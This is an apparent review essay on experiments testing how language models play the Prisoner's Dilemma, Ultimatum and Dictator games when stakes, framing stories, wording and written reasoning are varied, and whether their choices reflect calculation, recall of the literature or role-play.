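GPT-4 cooperated 88% of the time as first player in Bauer and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. In a similar dilemma a year later, it cooperated about 8% of the time. The two experiments used different prompts and payoffs, and possibly different versions of the model, so the gap has several possible causes. To find them, researchers have to keep the game the same and change its description. Akata and colleagues did this by renaming the options. Other studies changed the size of the payoffs, the story around the game and the sentences that explain the rules.

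In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect play. If all payoffs are ten times larger, each choice earns ten times as much on average, so the better choice stays the same. This also holds in Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion. With Guo's payoffs, a player with b = 0.4 gets a utility of 200 from cooperating with a cooperator and 300 − 120 = 180 from defecting against one. With payoffs ten times larger, the utilities are 2,000 and 1,800, so the player still cooperates.

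### Stakes in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, tested this prediction on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They noted that several earlier studies had relied on GPT-3.5 and had not tried different prompts, so they wrote two versions of their own prompt.

They copied a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, in which 162 Japanese students played one-shot dilemmas for 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player starts with that sum and either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who receives double. Sending the money counts as cooperating. With 100 yen, the payoff numbers are the same as in Guo's game.

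The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. Cooperating with someone who also cooperates costs a player 100 yen at the lowest stake and 400 yen at the highest, so people may be willing to do the right thing only when it costs little. Other human evidence is mixed. Polachek and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment and a British television game show in which people cooperated less when the stakes were larger, and an American show in which the stakes had little effect.

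Each model had to imagine being a Japanese college student and answer with one letter. One version of the prompt described the choice as sending or keeping money, and the other as choosing Strategy A or Strategy B. Both versions included the payoffs for every combination of choices, because the models had failed to work them out in earlier trials. Each model played as 400 simulated students per version, and each student played at all three stakes in a single conversation.

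| Model | Wording | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Send or keep | 53% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | Strategy A or B | 49% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Send or keep | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | Strategy A or B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Send or keep | 57% | 60% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Strategy A or B | 56% | 58% | 60% |

No model reproduced the human decline. With the "send or keep" wording, GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at higher stakes, while GPT-4 hardly changed. The new wording lowered GPT-3.5's cooperation at 400 yen by 17 percentage points, more than any change in stakes did. It also eliminated the little cooperation GPT-4 had shown. Polachek and colleagues call the effect of wording minor for GPT-4 and Gemini. That is fair in percentage points, but a researcher who used only the new wording would have concluded that GPT-4 never cooperates.

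All three models also cooperated most in the first game of a conversation and least in the third, whatever the stake. Polachek and colleagues warn that this could create a false relationship between stakes and cooperation. Across their four orders, the 100-yen game came first twice and third twice, while the 200-yen and 400-yen games each came first once, second twice and third once. Order alone could therefore explain a difference between 100 yen and the other two stakes, but not one between 200 and 400 yen, unless order had a different effect at each stake. With the first wording, GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated about four points more at 400 yen than at 200, a difference small enough to be chance. So the experiment is weak evidence that either model cooperates more when more money is involved.

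### From hundredths of a point to thousands

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested a much wider range, multiplying the payoffs of a ten-round dilemma by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Copies of five commercial models played 10,000 games in five languages. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, presented the payoffs as penalties to minimize, and gave each player a cooperative or selfish persona.

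Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over the five models described none of them well. Most of the change they had in common came from Grok 4.20.

When no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more with the cooperative persona, as expected. Scaling the penalties didn't change the incentives, so the models were probably reacting to the form of the numbers, such as a penalty of 0.06 instead of 6. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but told the player to maximize a reward.

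Larger payoffs do not always change how models play. Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10 in the one-shot dilemma about similar players, and found no qualitative change in the models' decisions. Their models reasoned in writing before answering, and the new payoffs were still whole numbers. Han and colleagues varied payoffs over a 100,000-fold range that included decimals, and their players had personas and interacted repeatedly. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

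### Offering money and giving it away

A generous offer in the Ultimatum Game can come from concern for the responder or from fear of rejection, but only concern can explain giving in the dictator game. If a proposer offers 40 of 100 dollars in the Ultimatum Game but would give only 15 as a dictator, fear of rejection can explain the other 25. If the proposer would give 40 in both games, fear of rejection adds nothing to the offer.

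*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) applies this comparison to ten models. Its Ultimatum Game comes from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which 916 people in villages in Northeast India played for 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum equalled about 1,600 hours of local wages. The paper adds a stake of 200,000 rupees and a matching prompt for the dictator game. Each model answered 300 times for each game and stake, though some models gave unusable answers.

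The table shows the average share offered in the Ultimatum Game. The last column shows the average share given away in the dictator game across all five stakes.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 34% | 22% |
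| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 13% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 7% |

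Two of the models appear as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the paper's text but as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in its list of model identifiers, so it is unclear which versions played.

People offered much less here than the usual 40%, probably because the instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Andersen and colleagues chose this wording to see how responders reacted to low offers. The models' prompts included the same explanation.

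The first five models in the table offered more in the Ultimatum Game than they gave away in the Dictator Game, except for GPT-3.5 at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues count this as strategic behaviour. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, which gave away almost nothing in the Dictator Game. In its written reasoning for the Ultimatum Game, it weighed how little it could offer without being refused. Its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more.

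The other five models gave away more, on average, when the other player had no power to refuse. GPT-4 gave away 49% as a dictator but offered only 22% on average in the Ultimatum Game. Neither generosity nor fear of rejection explains this, since neither gives a proposer a reason to offer less to someone who can refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to see the strategic difference between the games.

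But the Ultimatum Game prompt also contained a longer argument for giving little, including why the responder should accept a low offer. The dictator prompt stated that giving the minimum would earn the most money. GPT-4 may have followed the longer argument, much as GPT-3.5 may have followed Guo's hint that defection pays more. Removing the arguments from both prompts would show whether the models really ignore the risk of rejection.

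### Do the models respond to the size of the sum?

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as a share of the stake, as people's did. Its average offer was about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200, 6 out of 2,000 and 20 out of 20,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it may be able to take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is that a proposer who always offers close to the minimum will offer a smaller share of a larger sum, even if it ignores what the sum is worth. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly 1 rupee out of 20 every time and averaged 1 out of 200. Its average offer then rose to 19% at 2,000 rupees and fell back to 0.5% at 20,000.

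GPT-5.1's Ultimatum Game offers were steadier, but in the Dictator Game it gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. If the difference between the two games measures fear of rejection, that fear accounted for most of its Ultimatum Game offer at 2,000 rupees and almost none of it at 200,000. It is hard to think of a stable motive that would produce this pattern, so comparing the games at only one stake can be misleading about why a model is generous.

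A small change in wording sometimes had a larger effect than the stakes. Polachek and colleagues' Ultimatum Game prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version repeated this request just before the answer. Using a regression that accounts for stakes and wealth, they estimated that the repetition raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers by about 7 points, to exactly 30% every time. By comparison, a thousandfold increase in the stakes lowered people's average offer by 12 points.

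The repeated request did not generally make the models more like the people in India. GPT-4's offers, already slightly higher than theirs, rose further. The models may have associated "human" with the 30% to 50% offers reported in the research literature, which appear in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Some models also offered much less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, but prior wealth did not significantly affect people's offers.

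### Diplomats, executives and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, changed the story instead of the stakes. They presented a one-shot game as one of five encounters:

- a summit between two heads of state
- a meeting between two chief executives
- a conference where two industry leaders make a joint commitment on environmental rules
- a talk between teammates competing for a promotion
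- a chat between two friends seeking a compromise

In Lorè and Heydari's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 2. Three other games assigned the same four payoffs to different outcomes, so the researchers could compare the effect of the story with the effect of the payoffs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played each of the 20 combinations of story and game 300 times.

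GPT-4 always cooperated with a friend, in every game. In the other settings it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though less often in the environmental one. Its choices in these settings depended largely on which outcome was worth 10 points. It tended to cooperate when mutual cooperation was worth 10 and to defect when defecting against a cooperator was. This approach works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 played another game, Snowdrift, in much the same way, even though a Snowdrift player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating (3 points instead of 2).

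GPT-3.5 usually defected, and the story affected its choices more than the payoffs did. It often defected even in a game where cooperation was the dominant strategy. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3. Llama 2 distinguished between the four games better than GPT-4 did, but was also more influenced by the story.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) recalculates published cooperation rates for three models in these four games. It finds that describing the other player as a friend raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with the business setting, even after reducing the measured effects by 30% as a precaution.

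Lorè and Heydari argue that the story should not matter as long as the incentives are the same, but that holds only if the player wants nothing besides points. GPT-4 explained its cooperation with a friend by writing that "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship", while its explanation in the business setting was about profit. It also took the fact that the friends would play only once as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no later chance to repair the damage. A person who gave up 5 points to avoid betraying a friend would not be making a mistake. The friendship result therefore shows that the story changed what GPT-4 treated as the goal, and it is much weaker evidence of poor strategic reasoning than GPT-3.5's arithmetic.

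### A common enemy and a competitive market

Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, ran a similar test with predictions registered in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. The test demonstrated alter_ego, their free software toolkit for running experiments between language models or between models and people. They used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first in each round and the other sees that move before responding. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents and mutual defection 8. If only one defected, the defector got 28 cents and the cooperator nothing.

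One description was neutral, another gave the players a common enemy and a third made them competitors in a market. The human figures below come from an earlier one-shot experiment with the same payoffs and descriptions, while the models' figures are averages over ten rounds.

| Description | GPT-3.5 pairs | GPT-4 pairs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Common enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
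| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

Competition lowered cooperation by 17 percentage points among people, 20 in GPT-3.5 and 58 in GPT-4. The common enemy had no significant effect on people's cooperation but lowered GPT-4's by 24 points. Engel and colleagues had not expected GPT-4, the newer model, to be more sensitive than GPT-3.5. Round one is the fairest comparison with people. In that round, GPT-4 cooperated 50% to 70% of the time under competition, close to the human rate, so much of the gap between GPT-4 and people arose in later rounds.

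When two copies of a model play each other, a small effect of wording can grow into a large one. If a description makes one copy slightly more likely to defect, the other may retaliate, and both then base later moves on a history with more defections. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes measuring this growth by comparing how much a change of prompt affects play between two copies with how much it affects play against four fixed opponents, such as tit-for-tat.

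The descriptions differed in more than the relationship between the players. The neutral prompt stated that both players are "better off" if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated 97% of the time with this prompt, but it almost always defected when Guo's prompt stressed that defecting yields a higher payoff. These results suggest that GPT-3.5 acts on whichever fact the prompt emphasizes, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

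In the competition prompt, cooperating meant that the two firms "successfully exploit customers" and share a monopoly profit. Defecting could therefore be a refusal to join a cartel. Engel and colleagues tested seven more descriptions, two of which help to check this. In one, two companies bid for a government contract and cooperate by both asking a high price. In the other, two countries cooperate by not invading each other. GPT-4 cooperated about 37% of the time in the contract game, and the published averages imply a rate of about 99% in the war game. Conflict alone evidently didn't make GPT-4 defect, while its cooperation rates were low in both games where cooperating meant fixing prices. GPT-3.5 fits this explanation less well, because its implied rate in the war game was only about 55%, lower than in the market.

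### When the partner is a person

Engel and colleagues then had GPT-4 play as first mover against 304 people in Cologne, who earned real money. With the neutral description, cooperation fell to about 50%, from nearly 100% when two copies of GPT-4 played each other.

GPT-4 usually began by cooperating, but 41% of people defected in round one under the neutral description, and GPT-4 retaliated. People who cooperated in round one went on to earn 169 cents on average, compared with 102 for those who defected. Many people apparently did not expect GPT-4 to retaliate.

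The descriptions had much less effect in these games. GPT-4 cooperated about 16 percentage points more under the common-enemy description than under the neutral one, whereas with another copy of itself it had cooperated less. The competition description made no significant difference, and none of the descriptions significantly changed what people did. Engel and colleagues suggest that playing against a machine is such a strong frame that it outweighs the rest of the description.

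A simpler reason may be that once a person has defected and GPT-4 has retaliated, the history gives both players a stronger reason to defect than the opening story does. The prompt also told GPT-4 whether its partner was a human or another artificial intelligence, so the label and the partner's behaviour changed together. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate GPT-4's expectations about people from its reaction to what people did. They propose giving models recorded sequences of real people's moves, which would let later experiments change the label while keeping the moves the same.

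### Varied subjects or an unreliable measurement?

Some researchers find models useful because they are sensitive to their prompts. In most games, Horton's simulated subjects made varied choices only because he gave them different preferences. Engel and colleagues point out that people respond to framing too, because they infer from a description how others will behave and what behaviour is appropriate. Models learn from human language and could pick up the same cues. If so, cheap trials with models could help researchers decide which experiments to run on people. People play differently in a market setting than in a neutral one, so a model that played the same way in both would be a worse stand-in for them.

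Other researchers see the sensitivity as a reason to distrust the results. In a study by Polachek and colleagues, neither GPT-3.5 nor Gemini responded to the stakes or the order of the games as people should. Yet they note that both models, averaged over all stakes, cooperated about as often as people playing for 100 yen. A researcher who looked only at that average might have concluded that the models imitate people. Han and colleagues conclude that a cooperation rate is not a fixed trait of a model. Ye and colleagues, who compared neutral, moral and risk-focused descriptions of one dilemma, want researchers to test alternative prompts before drawing scientific conclusions from a simulation.

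The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of change. A story about competition gives a player information that people also use, so a simulated person should respond to it by a similar amount. Replacing a paragraph with a bulleted list, or repeating a request word for word, adds no information about the game. Models respond strongly to both kinds of change. Ye and colleagues' bulleted list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation more than the competition story changed GPT-4's. A researcher who uses only one prompt can't tell whether a simulated subject is responding to its assigned preference or to the way the prompt presents it.

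Some of the sensitivity may come from prompts that leave the player's goal open. Engel and colleagues chose not to tell the models to maximize their payoffs, to see how they would behave without that instruction. This left the story as one of the few clues to what the player should want. But stating a goal doesn't remove the sensitivity. Han and colleagues told their players to minimize their penalties, and the scale of the penalties still affected their choices.

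Testing several wordings is more dependable than testing one. When Phelps and Russell's experiment included random variations in format, the gap between altruistic and competitive players shrank by more than half. The smaller figure is better evidence about the roles because it does not depend on one layout. Some behaviour also persists when researchers try to avoid familiar wording. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several models cooperated more than people even though the choices were called blue and yellow and the prompt discouraged explicit game theory. However, that experiment used only one version of the prompt, and the paper recommends testing several in future work.

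## What the experiments show about reasoning

A model that offers 40 of 100 dollars in the Ultimatum Game may have reasoned from the payoffs, recalled text about the game, or acted out a character, either one a researcher described or one it learned in training. In the standard games, these processes often produce the same move, so researchers have to change the game so that they produce different moves.

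### What each explanation predicts

| Change to the experiment | The model works out the game | The model recalls text about it | The model acts out a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs make the familiar answer wrong | Choices follow the new payoffs | The familiar answer persists | Choices still suit the character, if the model can tell which option does |
| A disguise hides the game but keeps the payoffs | Little changes | Play changes, unless the model sees through the disguise | Little changes, unless the new story suggests another character |
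| The prompt drops the persona | Choices serve whatever goal remains | Little changes | Play moves towards the model's default character |

Recall is the hardest of the three to identify because the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma contains several different answers. Textbooks prove that defection is dominant, experiments show that about half of people cooperate at first, and popular accounts recommend tit-for-tat. A model relying on memory could recall any of these, and its move would depend on which one it recalled.

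A model prompted without a persona still has a character, because companies train their models to behave as helpful assistants. A helpful assistant may be generous without being asked.

The explanations are also compatible. A model might recall that tit-for-tat is a good strategy, then use the payoffs to identify the cooperative option.

### Swapping the meaning of "cooperate"

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tests GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, on the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, two prisoners who cooperate serve one year each and two who defect serve three. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years. The flipped version swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect", so two defectors serve one year each and a lone cooperator goes free. The game is still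 a Prisoner's Dilemma, but "defect" now names the cooperative move, so a model that follows the payoffs should swap its choices too.

Ong used three wordings and ran each version 20 times. The first names the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The second leaves out the name but keeps the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third describes two players who lose dollars by choosing X or Y. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or Y in the third wording.

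| Wording | Model | With written reasoning: standard, flipped | Without: standard, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | GPT-4o | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Names the game | Mistral-Nemo | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Omits the name | GPT-4o | 0%, 35% | 0%, 70% |
| Omits the name | Mistral-Nemo | 10%, 15% | 0%, 0% |
| X and Y | GPT-4o | 5%, 100% | 25%, 70% |
| X and Y | Mistral-Nemo | 11%, 75% | 0%, 90% |

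When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, whatever the word meant. They also mentioned tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation, in their written reasoning. Both results are what we would expect if the models were recalling what they had learned about the game.

In the flipped game, "cooperate" is the dominant strategy, since it brings a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does. A selfish player who calculated correctly would choose it, but would also choose "defect" in the standard game, which neither model ever did. The evidence for recall therefore comes from comparing the models' choices in the two versions.

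With the options labeled X and Y, both models mostly swapped their choices when the payoffs were flipped, so they could use the payoffs even without the familiar words. But that doesn't require working out a strategy. In one flipped run, GPT-4o wrote that it would "test cooperation initially by choosing Y". It had recognized the dilemma behind the neutral labels, used the payoffs to identify the cooperative option, and followed the usual advice to start by cooperating.

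Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4o with one wording of the game and seems to have hurt it with another. When the payoffs were flipped and the moves were called X and Y, GPT-4o chose the cooperative move in all 20 runs with reasoning and in 14 without it. When the flipped game kept the prisoner story and the familiar names for the moves, it cooperated in 7 runs with reasoning and in 14 without it. In some of its reasoning about the prisoner version, GPT-4o copied part of the new payoffs correctly but still wrote that a lone defector goes free. Ong suggests that reasoning can strengthen a presumption, but 20 runs are too few to be confident of that, and the experiment included no models trained to reason at length.

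### Paying responders to refuse

In the standard Ultimatum Game, a responder who refuses any positive offer gives up money. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed this by giving the responder 40 points for refusing a share of 100 points. A responder who wants the most points should then refuse every offer below 40, while one who reproduces typical human play would refuse offers below about a third of the total.

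These two rules differ only for offers between 30 and 40, because under both, a responder refuses lower offers and accepts higher ones. When the same models played both roles, seven of the nine never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders a fixed set of offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points), many times each, in the standard and altered games.

Twelve open models took part, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Their responses to the new payment varied widely:

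- R1-Distill, the only one trained to reason at length, refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above.
- Qwen3-14B's threshold rose from 25 to 33 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 33 to 40.
- Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10, and Mistral's from 50 to 45, although refusing had become more attractive.
- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game. In the altered game it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points.
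- Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both games, including 10 points when refusing would have paid 40.

Bin Tareaf concludes that one model in twelve set its threshold where the payoffs require. That figure may be slightly low. If the threshold is the highest offer a model still refuses, as the description of Qwen3-32B implies, then Qwen2.5-7B's threshold of 40 fits the payoffs as well as R1-Distill's, because a model earns the same whether it accepts or refuses 40.

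Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary, since people often refuse offers below a third. But a model that simply repeated the human boundary should also have refused low offers in the standard game, where the human results come from. Qwen3-32B began refusing only when refusal had a payoff, so the new payoff must have had some influence. The threshold of 30 could come from memory or from a careless comparison with 40.

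R1-Distill's success suggests that reasoning before answering helps a model use unfamiliar payoffs, but one model isn't enough to establish this. The comparison is also uneven because Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' ability to write out their reasoning before answering.

In the same study's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with standard payoffs, no model's cooperation rate fell within the 20% to 50% that Bin Tareaf takes as the human range. Ten models cooperated in at least 73% of their choices, and the other two in 7% or less. This counts against the models copying human averages, but it is consistent with them recalling advice to cooperate or a proof that defection is dominant. Three of ten models also defected in the last round of a game that gave them no incentive to do so, as if they remembered that players defect at the end.

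Some of the results fit none of the three explanations. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, with every word and payoff unchanged, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. The order should not matter if a model is calculating, remembering or staying in character.

### Recognizing the experiment

Ong and Bin Tareaf could detect recall because they changed the right answer. Most experiments use the standard game, where a model that reasons and one that recalls the answer may behave identically. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes this argument about a different game, in which players try to agree on a name. A model that recognizes the setup may follow training data in which groups in such experiments usually reach agreement.

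*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that newer models recognize experiments more often, and concludes that more capable models are less suitable for replicating those experiments. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use models in place of uninformed human subjects. It matters less for whether models reason, because a model can recognize a game and still calculate its payoffs, just as an economist who recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma can still notice that the payoffs have changed.

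One way to rule out recognition is to generate games that nobody has written about. Nie, Luo and colleagues did this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), using random payoff tables in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such games is often to choose randomly among several options. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that did well on famous games, had to find strategies close to equilibrium for both players. It had four attempts at each game, and one good answer counted as success.

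The model succeeded in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing every option equally often would have succeeded in 18%, 4% and 4% of these games. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the success rate with two options from 34% to 10%, perhaps because the model copied the form of the examples instead of solving the new game. After Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved games with two and three options, it succeeded in 61% of games with five. A model of this size can therefore learn to approximate the calculation, but its success with named games was not evidence that it could do so before this training.

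The Prisoner's Dilemma is much easier than these games. Finding the dominant strategy takes two comparisons and no randomizing between moves, so a model could fail on the random tables and still work out the dilemma. The test also required answers in a strict numerical format, which made it harder than a test that lets the model write out its reasoning.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* defends the opposite view, that models reason about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma instead of relying on memory. It accepts that the models know a great deal of the literature, and gives three arguments:

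- Many of the situations in its tournaments, especially matches between two language models, cannot have appeared in earlier competitions.
- The models have different strategic styles.
- The models' written explanations show them adapting to patterns in an opponent's play.

The first argument rules out memory of whole games, but a model could still have memorized a rule such as tit-for-tat, which gives a move after any history, including one that has never occurred before. The different styles could come from reasoning, but they could also come from training, because companies train their models on different text and reward different answers. The third argument is the strongest if the written explanations influence the moves.

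The study of similar players provides better evidence of calculation. When cooperation became more valuable, three models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity.

### Sadness, disgust and refused offers

Researchers also compare models with people by testing whether the same influences change their choices. In human studies, people who feel sad or disgusted refuse more low offers in the Ultimatum Game. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that most of the language models they tested shifted in the same direction.

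The responders gave one-word answers to every whole-dollar offer below half the pot, for pots of 5 to 15 dollars, a total of 47 combinations. The researchers induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt, using a persona or a short story, or by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations.

Emotional prompts and changes to the models' activations produced different kinds of written reasoning. After an emotional prompt, the models usually reasoned calmly about what a person with that feeling would do, which Tak and colleagues summarize as "because I feel X, I choose Y". This closely resembles acting out a character. The prompts' effects were often more extreme than in people. In a gambling task, a prompt describing even mild fear made the model stop gambling altogether. Changing the activations gave the reasoning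 an emotional tone and generally had smaller, more gradual effects.

The researchers suggest caution about the Ultimatum Game results because the game is widely studied, and the models' training text probably describes how emotions affect it. A model could associate sadness with refusal because its training text covers those experiments, or because stories in that text often show unhappy people reacting badly to unfair treatment. Neither explanation requires the model to have anything like sadness.

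This concern also applies to experiments that change the activations. Their prompts no longer need emotional words, but the model may still have learned from text to associate sadness with refusal.

On other tasks, the models did not reproduce every published effect. In human studies, angry people recommend less welfare assistance, but the main model, Qwen3-4B, recommended more when anger was induced through its activations. Emotion effects were also less stable in judgments about written scenarios, which the researchers had altered to reduce contamination. Familiarity may have helped the models in the Ultimatum Game, which could explain the difference, but the researchers attribute it to the scenarios leaving more room for interpretation. Repeating the emotional treatment with a disguised Ultimatum Game would test the role of familiarity more directly.

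### Do written reasons cause the choice?

A reason that a model writes before choosing can affect the choice. But the model might have made the same choice without writing it, and the reason might only repeat the prompt's wording.

Earlier experiments gave reason to doubt that GPT-4's choices followed from its reasoning. GPT-4 players with a fair persona often made a suitable choice in the last round but gave a mistaken argument for it. GPT-4 also predicted an alternating partner's moves correctly but did not use the prediction to choose its own.

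Researchers can test how reasoning affects a model's choices by removing it, adding it or altering it. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma under the basic prompt, and that asking it to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points. Writing before choosing can therefore change what a model does, but the reason the model gives may not be what changed its choice. A request to think carefully could also suggest that the obvious, cooperative answer is wrong.

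Tak and colleagues added the activation pattern for an emotion only while the model wrote its reasoning, and stopped before it wrote the answer. In several tasks involving risk, the model's choices changed about as much as when they added the pattern throughout. Much of the effect therefore seems to arise while the model is reasoning.

Even this does not prove that the intervention affected the answer through the written reasoning. When a model writes its answer, it uses both the earlier text and stored internal results from processing that text, and the intervention had altered those results too. Giving only the written reasoning to an unaltered copy of the model and asking it to choose would separate the effect of the words from that of the stored results.

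### Longer histories, with and without reasoning

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a test of reasoning with a test of how much history the model can see. Copies of seven open models played up to 500 rounds of four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoff numbers as Guo's. The prompt included between 0 and 80 past rounds, an instruction to maximize long-run payoff, and a stated 99% chance that each round would lead to another. That chance is far above the 50% needed for two grim trigger players to be in equilibrium, so cooperation can be the self-interested choice.

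The models reasoned before each move in one condition and gave only the move in the other. The table shows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma for four of the seven models.

| Model | Reasoning | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | On | 47% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Off | 87% | 97% | 85% | 71% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | On | 82% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
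| Mistral-7B | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | On | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | On | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all four games, Liu and colleagues found that a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. They call this the "memory curse" and report that reasoning often makes it worse. Their most dramatic example comes from a different game, the Trust Game. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it.

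Reasoning had a much smaller effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Five of the seven models cooperated nearly always once they could see any history, with or without reasoning. Cooperation collapsed only in GPT-OSS-20B, where it ended at a similar level with and without reasoning, but the collapse began at a shorter history length with reasoning.

Reasoning has its largest effect in this game when there is no history. The seven models cooperated in 87% to 100% of rounds without reasoning and in 3% to 82% with it. A model that reasons may take the missing history to mean that nobody can retaliate, which would make defection the better choice. It may also recall the textbook proof for defection. But according to the prompt, the other player will see the move in future rounds, so there could still be a reason to cooperate.

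Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content reduces cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record of defections had evidently reduced it more than the amount of text had.

The researchers also counted words in the models' reasoning. In the combinations where cooperation lasted, the models used more words about the long term and fewer about past events and risk. A history of mutual cooperation could produce both this wording and the cooperative moves, so the counts don't show that thinking about the future sustained cooperation. Some models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their explanations but kept cooperating.

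A training experiment by Liu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations collected from a third game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation then rose from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, though it had trained on neither. Its cooperation also rose from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and the lower claim earns a bonus. The cooperative option has a different label there than in the training game, so the model had learned to do more than repeat one label.

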